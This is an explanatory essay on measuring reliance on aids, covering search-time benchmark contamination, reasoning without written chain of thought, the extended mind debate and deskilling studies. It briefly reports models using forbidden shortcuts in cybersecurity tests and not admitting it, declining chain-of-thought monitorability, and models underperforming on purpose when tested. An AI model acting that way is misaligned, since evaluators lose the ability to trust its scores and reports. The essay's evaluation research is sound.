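On HLE, the most thorough of the three agents was over 20 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others. The copies may have helped, but the contaminated questions may also have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran those questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, the same agent had seemed to gain nothing from the copies in the first comparison, but its accuracy on the contaminated questions also fell when it could no longer reach them.

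The 15% applies only to the contaminated questions. If it means percentage points, the effect on a whole HLE score is about 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points. That is small, but top-ranked models can have very close scores, and Han and colleagues note that a one-point change could alter the order on HLE.

Blocking one site is also a limited test. The researchers identified copies by searching web addresses for the benchmark's name, so they would have missed a copy on a personal blog. They could also have counted some harmless pages, since an address containing "athlete" includes the letters "hle".

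To look for leaks elsewhere, they limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. Some of the lost points may have come from leaked answers and some from newer pages that were legitimately useful. The date filter was also incomplete because it relied on information that some pages don't provide.

Benchmark owners already try to prevent leaks. Some require people to request access, and some add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that marks the file as one AI developers should keep out of their training data. Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded open copies of restricted benchmarks, sometimes after removing the canary string.

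### Three grades of leakage

Finding a benchmark's name in a web address doesn't mean that the model has seen an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish three grades of leakage:

| Grade | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result whose address points to the benchmark or a site that hosts such material |
| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer |
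| Explicit answer leakage | The question and its correct answer |

They detected the first grade from web addresses and the second from overlap between the question and the page. For the third, they had another AI model judge whether the page gave away the answer. On one benchmark that people had also checked by hand, that model found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

The researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. The worst affected set was MedMCQA, which draws on medical exams that many websites reproduce. The agent found explicit answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions, or 24%. It was about 95% accurate on those and 85% on the rest.

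The agent's accuracy on MedMCQA also rose from 19% at the step where it found the leaked answer to 79% at the next step. The 19% baseline is probably too low, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent hadn't proposed an answer yet. Still, such a large jump in one step is good evidence that the agent copied the answer.

The first two grades had no such consistent effect. On MedMCQA, the agent got only 62% right when it found the question without the answer, perhaps because it kept searching for the exact wording only when a question was hard.

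Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, but this is weaker evidence. The figure seems to come from the 149 HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no detected leakage. The two scores cover different sets of questions, and the gap could easily be chance. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them could have added at most two points. The same calculation would imply that leakage lowered the scores on MedQA and MedMCQA.

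A model can also find many answers online without depending on them. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. A log of the pages it visited would show that it found many leaked answers, but only the run without search shows how little its score depended on them.

Evaluators can't reliably tell whether a model relied on outside help by asking it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which models searched the internet for solutions and tried other forbidden shortcuts. When the evaluators asked about this afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

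### Giving every model the same documents

Another way to prevent search-time contamination is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents, much as an examiner might supervise a test and allow only one textbook. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that usually take a long search to answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* includes 830 questions and 100,195 web documents, according to *CORE* (2026). Some documents support the answers, and others are "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

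A fixed collection makes tests easier to repeat, because pages don't appear, change or vanish between runs. It also lets evaluators change one part of the system at a time. BrowseComp-Plus gave the same agents better search tools, and they answered more questions correctly with fewer searches. On the open web, a search company might improve its product between two tests, and the evaluator would mistake that for an improvement in the model.

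However, searching 100,000 documents, many of them chosen for these questions, may be easier than searching the web. *CORE* also uses a version with the same type of questions and about 553 million documents that others had collected independently of the benchmark. But a larger collection is harder to check for leaked answers.

### Answering from memory instead of searching

Even with a fixed collection, a model may already know the answer, and an evaluator may then make the reverse error of crediting it with research when it answered from memory.

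*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested whether models depend on outside help by taking away all their tools. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, they scored 73.0% and 69.8%. Someone who saw only the assisted scores would think the models were about equally good at research, although search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

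These figures count a question as solved if the model got it right in at least one of four tries, which makes its memory look more reliable than it is. A model that solves 44.5% of questions this way could be right in as few as 11% of its tries, if it got each of those questions right only once.

The researchers then gave models the BrowseComp-Plus collection but removed every document that supported the answers. You might expect the models to do about as well as they did from memory. Instead, all six did much worse:

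| Model | No search | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of all six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that the models mainly use search to confirm guesses from memory, and give up good guesses they can't confirm. The search logs offer some support for this. More than half of the models' queries started from information that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in a document. When they retrieved a supporting document, they used it less than a third of the time.

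However, the test changed more than whether evidence was available. The hard negatives remained, so the models were searching a collection full of documents that looked relevant but didn't help answer the question. Part of the fall may reflect how easily such documents mislead the models, which is a different weakness from depending on memory.

A more direct way to rule out memory is to ask about events after the model's training. The *LiveBrowseComp* benchmark has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before it was built, such as software vulnerabilities and sports results. Reviewers discarded any question that people could answer from older sources. Every model scored below 2% without tools.

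With tools, the 11 models scored 28% to 43% on the new questions, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions (the paper's abstract gives 25 to 40). The two sets were about equally hard for people using web search, who solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

Memory probably explains some but not all of this fall. If it explained all of it, MiniMax M2.5 should have lost the most, because it had by far the best score without tools. It fell by 32 points, while GLM 5.1 fell by 34 despite answering only about half as many questions from memory. Search-time contamination may also have raised the BrowseComp scores, because older questions have had more time to leak onto the web. Search engines may also be worse at finding obscure pages that are only a few weeks old, which would hurt every model.

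The questions also need regular replacement, because models trained on later data may have memorized the answers. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses AI agents to write its 800 questions from recent web pages, which makes them easier to replace. Models scored below 11% on it without tools and below 50% with them. Even when the questions are new, a model may guess some answers or work them out from what it already knows, so evaluators should still run the test without search.

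### Written reasoning as an aid

Most current models can write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text itself but can use it like scratch paper. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens and does a limited amount of computation for each one. After writing down an intermediate result, it can read it back and use it in the next step.

Evaluators can measure how much a model depends on its written reasoning by shortening or forbidding it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off partway and made it answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same, the model hadn't needed the rest of the reasoning. How often the answer changed varied widely between tasks. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit seemed to come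 from what the model wrote, not just from having more tokens to compute with.

More recent tests forbid written reasoning altogether. *Think Fast*, by Gould, Ward and colleagues, did this with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then ran 37 of those benchmarks on a newer OpenAI model. The researchers told the model not to plan or check anything and to begin its reply with the final answer, and they confirmed that it had produced no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares some of the model's scores with those of the older GPT-5.5, also tested without written reasoning.

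| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The researchers gave it instructions they had not used with GPT-5.5, and these seemed to help, so they may explain part of its lead. But wording alone is unlikely to raise a score from 1% to 55%.

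To put different tasks on one scale, researchers record or estimate how long each one takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had an estimated time horizon of about 3 minutes, though the plausible range ran from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on an assumption about how it would perform on longer tasks. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had few long tasks on which it might fail. A curve fitted to the real results gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the plausible range. The researchers considered that too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.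 With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, it was 43 minutes. Adding longer real tasks would be a better solution.

AISI found a similar change using only maths problems. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. Evaluators often read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening.

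The trend may continue as models improve generally. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written working when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Since developers try to lower perplexity anyway, they may unintentionally reduce models' need for written reasoning.

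A better score without written reasoning doesn't always mean less dependence on it. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 without written reasoning and 80 with it, and its successor scores 77 and 98. The gap has fallen from 40 points to 21, but it couldn't have been more than 23, because the successor couldn't score above 100. On harder problems, written reasoning might still add 40 points or more. Evaluators need both scores, on questions hard enough that the model doesn't get nearly everything right even with written reasoning.

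Written reasoning is also harder to take away than a search tool. GPT-6 Astra's score on competition maths rose by about 12 points when researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. The numbers contained nothing about the problem, so the model was presumably using the extra tokens to do more computation. Lanham and colleagues found no such gain from filler tokens in 2023. A model like this may need the extra tokens but not the written reasoning, and a test that removes both at once can't show which one it depends on.

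A low score without written reasoning is ambiguous too. The model may be unable to solve the problem, confused by the unusual instructions, or underperforming on purpose. Evaluators can try several sets of instructions and keep the best score, but a better set might still raise it. It's therefore safer to treat that score as the least the model can do without writing its reasoning down.

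## When the score with AI is the right one to measure

Most people will work with AI available, and a programmer who uses it every day may reasonably ask why her employer should judge her ability by a test that takes it away. Some philosophers go further and argue that a tool can be part of its user's mind, in which case a test without the tool would measure only part of that mind.

### A notebook as part of a mind

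In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

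Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about reasoning, using the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, but turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit, not just to move it into position. Clark and Chalmers argue that if turning the shape counts as thinking when players do it in their heads, it should also count when they do it on the screen.

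On this view, depending on an aid isn't necessarily a weakness. A person's score may fall when she loses the aid, but as Clark and Chalmers point out, her performance would also fall if she lost part of her brain. An examiner who took away Otto's notebook and asked him for the museum's address would learn little about how well he finds his way around New York.

Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people carry in their heads are worth studying in their own right, but they think the important question is whether a resource is there when someone needs it. Otto can lose his notebook, and although Inga always has her brain with her, it isn't perfectly reliable either. She can't use her memory properly when she is asleep or drunk, but nobody would say that she has lost her belief about where the museum is.

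### Whether a chatbot qualifies

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. A chatbot has some of them:

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A student's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | Only for heavy users |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Usually, with a phone and a connection |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | Often |
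| The person consciously accepted the information in the past | Yes, before writing it down | Not if the answer is new |

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their criteria for being part of a person's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That describes many more people today. When participants in Shaw and Nave's study opened a chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they usually followed it, which is fairly close to automatic acceptance.

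Evaluators call automatic acceptance of an AI's answers overreliance. Heersmink and Knight (2018), in *Distributed learning*, note that Otto, the notebook user in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, doesn't need to evaluate his notes each time because he accepted the information when he wrote it down. A student who automatically accepts a chatbot's new answer has never checked it. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that past acceptance was necessary. Without that requirement, a gullible student would have a better claim to an extended mind than a careful one, so the theory is a poor guide to who deserves a high mark.

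The four features concern stored beliefs, but people also use chatbots to reason, and Tetris is a closer comparison for that use. A student who spends an hour working on a proof with a chatbot, testing its suggestions and correcting its mistakes, may be part of a joint thinking process, while one who pastes in the question and copies the answer contributes very little. Clark still defends the general idea in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which argues that people naturally build thinking systems that include tools.

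### The pencil objection

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock the extended mind theory by asking, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They have Clark answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of assuming that anything closely connected to a thinking system must be part of it. But nerves make a muscle contract without being part of the muscle.

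Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the pencil doesn't need to think. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. This answers the joke, but Clark still has to explain which connected objects belong to the system and which are only tools.

Adams and Aizawa think whether an object is part of a person's mind depends on what happens inside the object. They say thinking must involve states that have meaning without anyone agreeing on what they mean. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test because they get their meaning from social convention. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions because they process information differently from electronic devices. AI can now do both, so those examples no longer support their argument. They could still argue that AI does these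 things by a different kind of process, and that connecting it to a person doesn't make it part of her.

A chatbot that could think would create another problem for the extended mind argument, because it might be more like a second person than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs might partly depend on another's mind, such as an accountant's. But a school wouldn't give a student exam credit for her accountant's answers, even if she trusted him completely and could always phone him.

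An examiner doesn't have to settle this dispute. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that a person's tools can be part of her mind, the examiner may still want to know what she can do without them. An employer may want to know what she can do with them even if Adams and Aizawa are right.

### Crutches and bridges

Schools already allow some aids without much argument. *Should Students Use the Web During Exams?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that nobody would ask students to hand in their pens and paper before an exam, but people are less sure about laptops and search engines.

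In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard relates the choice of aids to what a student is learning to do. Educators call temporary help "scaffolding". For example, a teacher might work through sums on a whiteboard until a child can do them in her head. Another child might learn the basics the same way and then learn to do harder sums on a calculator. Pritchard compares the teacher's help to the scaffolding around a bridge, and the calculator to part of the bridge itself. He concludes that schools should test the first child without aids, while a test with the calculator may be the best way to assess the second.

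The skills students need to have without help can also change. Before 1971, British money had 12 pennies to a shilling and 20 shillings to a pound, and shoppers had no pocket calculators, so schools had a practical reason to teach complicated mental arithmetic. Decimal currency and electronic tills made that skill less useful. Pritchard thinks schools can respond to such changes without lowering their standards.

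Heersmink and Knight distinguish three kinds of assessment. In the first, students use an aid as a temporary crutch while they learn. In the second, the aid counts as part of what they know. In the third, the examiner deliberately removes an aid that has become part of how the students work. Heersmink and Knight compare this to knocking down a bridge and watching how people try to cross. That might show how well people would cope in an emergency, but it would be an odd way to find out how well they normally cross.

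Heersmink and Knight's main example is Denmark, which piloted internet access in high school exams and then expanded it. Students could use most websites, but not ones that let them communicate with each other. In maths, they could look up formulas and check their results, but they still had to know which formulas to look for. Danish language exams asked them to interpret and combine sources such as speeches and film clips. Heersmink and Knight admit that students could also use the internet to look up facts they should have learned, which is closer to using it as a crutch.

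These rules are harder to apply to a chatbot, because it can interpret the speech or choose the formula as well as look it up. An exam that allows web search may therefore test research skills well, while the same exam with a chatbot mainly tests whether students can spot a bad answer.

Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology‑Education Tension*, doubts that the extended mind theory can guide teachers much, because even its supporters disagree about when a tool becomes part of someone's mind. He adds that extending one ability can weaken another. He suggests asking how much of the work a person still does. Someone can follow a satnav's directions passively, or combine them with landmarks and routes they remember. They reach their destination either way, but they do much of the navigating themselves only when they also use their memory.

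### Effects with a technology and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) makes a distinction that explains why both scores can be useful. Effects *with* a technology are what people achieve while using it, and effects *of* a technology are changes in what they can do later without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who plays more rhythmically with a metronome, which is an effect with the metronome. If her sense of rhythm also improves, that is an effect of it.

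The invented student who practised with AI for a month has a dependence of 35 points, which is the effect with AI, and a skill loss of 10 points, which is the effect of practising with AI. An employer can report the same 35 points as a benefit that a teacher would report as a warning.

In the Turkish trial, GPT Base raised pupils' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. A school that wants to know whether pupils learned more maths needs the exam scores. A company choosing software to help its staff solve similar problems might care more about the practice scores, although GPT Base would still have been a poor choice because it made so many mistakes.

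Salomon and colleagues argued that both effects depend on how mindfully people work with the technology. This would help explain why the same chatbot can affect students differently, but the evidence is mostly correlational.

### What happened with calculators

Schools had a similar argument about calculators. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies of school mathematics, Aimee Ellington separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't. Students improved in calculation and problem solving when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. Results were mixed when students were tested without calculators, but she found no sign that using them had held back students' mathematical skills.

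An average can hide harm to some students. An earlier meta-analysis of 79 studies, published by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, also found that calculators generally did not harm students' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was grade 4, where sustained use seemed to hinder the basic skills of average students. Children that age are still learning arithmetic, so a calculator is more likely to do the calculations they need to practise.

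Calculators are only limited evidence about AI because they replace fewer of the skills a maths test measures. Suppose a coat costs £60 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. A student with a calculator still has to work out that she must divide 60 by 0.8, which gives £75. If she adds 20% to £60 instead, she will get £72, which is wrong. A chatbot can read the question, choose the method and explain the answer, so the student may only have to photograph the question.

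This affects how much we can learn about a student from an assisted score. Students who understand percentages will still do better than students who don't when both have a calculator, but that difference can disappear when both have a chatbot, as it can in homework marks. Measuring how well people work with AI therefore requires tasks that the AI can't reliably do alone.

It also helps to test the AI by itself. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 85 alone, and together they score 82. The person scored 22 points higher with AI, but the AI would have scored 3 points higher without the person. Someone who saw only the 60 and the 82 would think the two worked well together.

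### Estimating two abilities

Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann developed a way to estimate people's ability with AI separately from their ability alone. They published a first version in 2025 and extended it in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). The method uses item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Without the difficulty estimates, someone might seem to benefit from AI only because the questions she answered with it were easier.

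The model gives each person an individual ability *θ* and a collaborative ability *κ* (kappa). In a simplified version, if *b* is the difficulty of a question, then

chance of a right answer alone = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

chance of a right answer with AI = 1 / (1 + e^−(*κ* − *b*))

Here are two invented people answering a question of difficulty 0:

| | *θ* | *κ* | Chance of a right answer alone | Chance of a right answer with AI |
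|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1.0 | 1.5 | 73% | 82% |
| Second person | −0.5 | 2.0 | 38% | 88% |

If one applicant did much better than another without AI but slightly worse with it, an employer who tested both without AI would pick the first, even if the job always allowed AI.

The researchers also extended the model to include how well the AI does on each question by itself, so they could examine whether a person's skills matter more on questions where the AI is weak or where it is strong.

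In the 2025 version, Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to data from 667 people and found that collaborative ability was distinct from individual ability. People with better theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and intend, did better with AI, but not alone. Theory of mind also predicts how well people work in human teams. Perhaps it helps people notice what an AI hasn't understood and explain it. The result is a correlation, though, so some related trait could explain it.

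If working with AI and working alone are distinct abilities, a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Among Li and Bianchi's Othello players, those who did better with AI even tended to do worse alone afterwards. Collaborative ability may also change more quickly than individual ability, since a new model can make an old way of working with AI unnecessary. An employer might have to retest collaborative ability whenever the company changes its software.

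### Supervised and open assessments

Some universities now assess students both with and without AI. In 2025, the University of Sydney began dividing assessments into "secure" ones, which students take under supervision, and "open" ones, in which they may use AI. Fawns and O'Shea (2018), in *Distributed Learning and Isolated Testing*, had already called for assessments that test understanding and also encourage students to use technology and other people's help.

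The university can use the secure assessments to check that students have learned what their degree requires. The open ones give students practice with the tools they will probably have later. This policy also avoids a ban that teachers couldn't enforce and that would mainly disadvantage students who obeyed it.

Teachers can allow AI in a secure, supervised assessment, and that may be the best way to measure how well a student works with it. On an unsupervised assignment, one student may have a better model than another, or a friend may have done the work. Under supervision, everyone can have the same model and the same amount of time, and the examiner can keep a record of what each student asked it.

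A single final grade can still hide the difference. Suppose one student scores 50 on the secure assessments and 90 on the open ones, and another scores 70 on both. If the two kinds count equally, both students get 70. Someone reading their transcripts won't know that the first student may struggle without AI. A university could avoid this by reporting the two marks separately, or by requiring students to pass the secure assessments whatever their open marks.

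### Choosing the score

The best rule is to test people under the conditions they will face after the decision that the test informs. People who will have AI should be tested with it, unless the next thing they have to learn depends on what they know without it.

| Decision | Score to use |
|---|---|
| Whether a student is ready for a course that builds on this one | Unassisted, after a delay |
| Whether practising with AI helps students learn | Unassisted, compared with students who practised without AI |
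| Whom to hire for a job where AI is always available | Assisted, with the tools the job provides |
| Whether a company should buy an AI tool | Assisted, compared with the same work without the tool |
| Whether staff could keep working during an outage | Unassisted, on the tasks that can't wait |

The rule is harder to apply when someone's job is to check the AI's work. A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses works with the AI, which suggests testing her with it. But if the AI is right on nearly every case in the test, she could score high by agreeing with everything. The hospital should include cases where it knows the AI is wrong, and count how many of those mistakes she catches and how many correct diagnoses she rejects. It should also test her without AI if she may have to make diagnoses when the system is down.

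## Where the comparison between learners, AI users and models breaks down

A student, a working programmer and an AI model could each score 90 with an aid and 55 without it, a dependence of 35 points. But the student may have missed a chance to learn, the programmer may only have saved time, and the model is as capable as it was before the test. An evaluator who borrows a method from education therefore has to check which conclusions still hold.

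### Forming a skill and applying one

A teacher who sets an exercise already has the answers and wants the student to get better at finding them, so an AI that supplies them defeats the purpose. A programmer's employer wants a working program and may not mind how much of it an AI wrote.

Fan describes the student as being in the formation state, still acquiring an ability, and the programmer as being in the stock state, mostly applying an ability she already has. The same person can be in both states at once, in different fields. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, according to Anthropic, but they were learners when it came to the library they had to use, which was new to them. An evaluator therefore can't tell from someone's job whether heavy AI use is replacing practice she needs.

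It's also less obvious which support to remove when testing a worker than when testing a student. For the second document in their experiment, Kewenig and colleagues removed the planning questions but left the AI. Workers who had answered the questions the first time still wrote slightly better documents, by about 0.2 SD, and gave the AI clearer instructions. They had become better at working with AI, at least for the rest of that session, but the result doesn't show whether they could write better alone. Kewenig and colleagues note that most evidence about losing ability comes from studies of learning rather than knowledge work. A loss of ability among pupils learning percentages is weak evidence that an accountant who uses AI will forget how to calculate them.

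### What usage records and learning studies can show

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, while researchers who test people without AI usually have at most about a thousand participants. Fan argues that these two kinds of data seem to conflict about AI and skills mainly because they measure different things, and calls the missing information between them the stock–formation gap.

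| | Usage records | Learning studies |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly skilled workers | Mostly students and novices |
| What they measure | Tasks, styles of use and output | Change in unassisted ability |
| What they miss | Whether users are learning | Years of everyday use across a population |

Fan compared AI use across 670 US occupations and found more of it in those that require more education. On the Anthropic Economic Index's measure, exposure to AI averaged 12% to 13% in occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree or more, and under 1% in those that need little preparation. These figures describe occupations, so they can't show whether a particular user is experienced or new to the job. The records also include many learners, with coursework making up about one in eight conversations on one major assistant.

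A company that sees its users finish more programs each month therefore can't conclude that they have become better programmers, or worse ones.

Learning studies are limited too, because the help a system offers doesn't determine how much of the work people do themselves. A trial that randomly assigns people hints or answers can therefore show that offering hints helps them learn, but not that doing more of the thinking does.

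Fan proposes labelling each conversation by who planned, produced and checked the work. The labels would have to vary among students who used the same version of the AI. If every student whose AI gave hints got one label and every student whose AI gave answers got another, the labels would only show which version each student used.

For students who consent, Fan would then link their conversations to tests taken without AI, some of them after a delay and on new kinds of problem. Detecting effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD would take thousands of students. Fan's own attempt with existing data from 181 students was inconclusive. The students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted.

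### When the assistant is right

Much of the risk to a working user comes from wrong answers, but a learner can lose practice even when the assistant is always right. Researchers sometimes call both problems overreliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the term includes following an AI when it is wrong. *Brainrot* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for delegating tasks at the expense of one's own capabilities.

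Two questions separate the problems: whether the assistant is right, and whether the person will later need the skill without it.

| | Will need the skill later | Won't need the skill later |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | A student copies a correct proof before an exam: skill loss | A tourist orders from a correctly translated menu: no harm |
| Assistant is wrong | A trainee doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis: overreliance and skill loss | A tourist orders the wrong dish because of a bad translation: overreliance |

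The tourist might have learned a few words of the language without the translation, so she may have lost some skill too, but that doesn't harm her if she never goes back.

Overreliance and skill loss can therefore occur separately, and a test for one can miss the other. A user who rejects every wrong answer an evaluator plants may still be losing a skill because she no longer practises it. Wu and colleagues' simulated puzzle assistant was always right, so nobody could overrely on it, but people who could use it easily still seemed to improve less than people without it. Someone who has lost no skill may also accept a wrong answer because she is tired.

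*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, blurs this distinction. It attributes the loss of existing skills to repeated automation bias, which usually means deferring to a machine even when it is wrong. But it also notes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, and even reasonable delegation reduces practice.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI software continuously for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

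People don't always know in advance whether they will need a skill. The surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he told a conference, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Better technology made the old skill less necessary, but patients who had complications before then still needed a surgeon who had it, and this one case doesn't show how often new technology will arrive in time.

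### What people would have done without AI

A pupil without AI still has to do the set exercise. She might copy from a classmate or hand in nothing, but the teacher knows which practice the AI could have replaced. A worker without AI might do the same task, do a different one or leave it undone.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. That 27% included documentation, small tools and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand.

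Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* found that 27% of the work people did with Claude was work no one would have done without it. If the same share applies to an engineer's 100 tasks with Claude, AI can have replaced her own practice on at most 73. The real number is probably lower, because the 73 include any tasks that a colleague would have done. The 27% is also rough, because people were estimating and could choose only from bands of 20 percentage points.

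A backend engineer who built a complex user interface with Claude told Anthropic, "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time." This engineer might depend very heavily on AI in a test of building interfaces. That wouldn't show skill loss, because without Claude the engineer probably wouldn't have practised building interfaces at all.

The same problem affects estimates of how much work AI saves, such as the Offloading Score. If nobody would have done the task by hand, the AI has added work rather than saved it. The choice of task can also depend on AI, as when developers in METR's study withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it.

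### Carry-over between tests

People learn from taking a test, so whether they work with AI first or second can change the result. Suppose a person would score 50 on a first test without AI, AI adds 14 points to her score, and practice on the first test adds 6 points to the second.

| Order | Score alone | Score with AI | Measured dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone first | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| AI first | 56 | 64 | 8 |

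Neither order gives the true figure of 14. Researchers can randomly assign half the participants to each order and average the results, which gives (20 + 8)/2 = 14. This works only if taking the first test with AI raises the next score as much as taking it without AI. If working with AI adds only 2 points to the next score, people who start with AI will score 52 alone, so their measured dependence will be 12 and the average will be 16.

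The 4 points from those people's missed practice are skill loss, which would interest a teacher, but they are a source of error for a researcher who wants only to measure dependence.

Carry-over isn't a problem when a model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, because an evaluator can run identical copies with and without a search tool, in any order. But she has to delete any notes the software saves between runs, since they could carry over answers.

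An evaluator can't treat a model's dependence on search as a sign that searching has made it worse, because nothing the model does during the test changes its weights. A model that scores 60 with search and 30 without it would also have scored about 30 if it had never used search. Skill loss becomes possible only if the developer trains the model further on work it did with search. To measure that loss, the developer would have to train another copy on similar work done without search and compare the two, much as researchers compare groups of pupils.

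### Different reasons to hide

If the rules of a take-home exam forbid AI, a student who uses it has a reason to hide it. Most people who use an assistant at work aren't breaking a rule, so a company can usually take its records of their conversations at face value. A worker who doesn't mention that AI drafted a report may think it doesn't matter.

Surveys of AI use can be inaccurate even when users answer honestly, because users can misjudge how much of the work they did themselves. Kewenig and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which the AI contributed 11% to 26% of the work of shaping users' goals, more than the users realised.

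Measuring reliance can also give people a reason to hide it. Fan wants researchers to control any data that links students' conversations to their test results, rather than the teachers who grade students or the people who handle discipline. If an employer used such data to decide whom to promote, workers might move their conversations to private accounts, and the records would show less reliance than before.

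Students usually want high marks, and supervision makes their scores more trustworthy. But a model may underperform on purpose in response to signs that it is being tested, so an obvious test may make its score less trustworthy. Evaluators therefore also need tests that look like ordinary use.

### Doctors who lost their AI on some days

Skilled workers in some jobs are in much the same position as learners, because they will need to do the work without AI. The best-known study of this looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers.

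*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, switching it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after its arrival.

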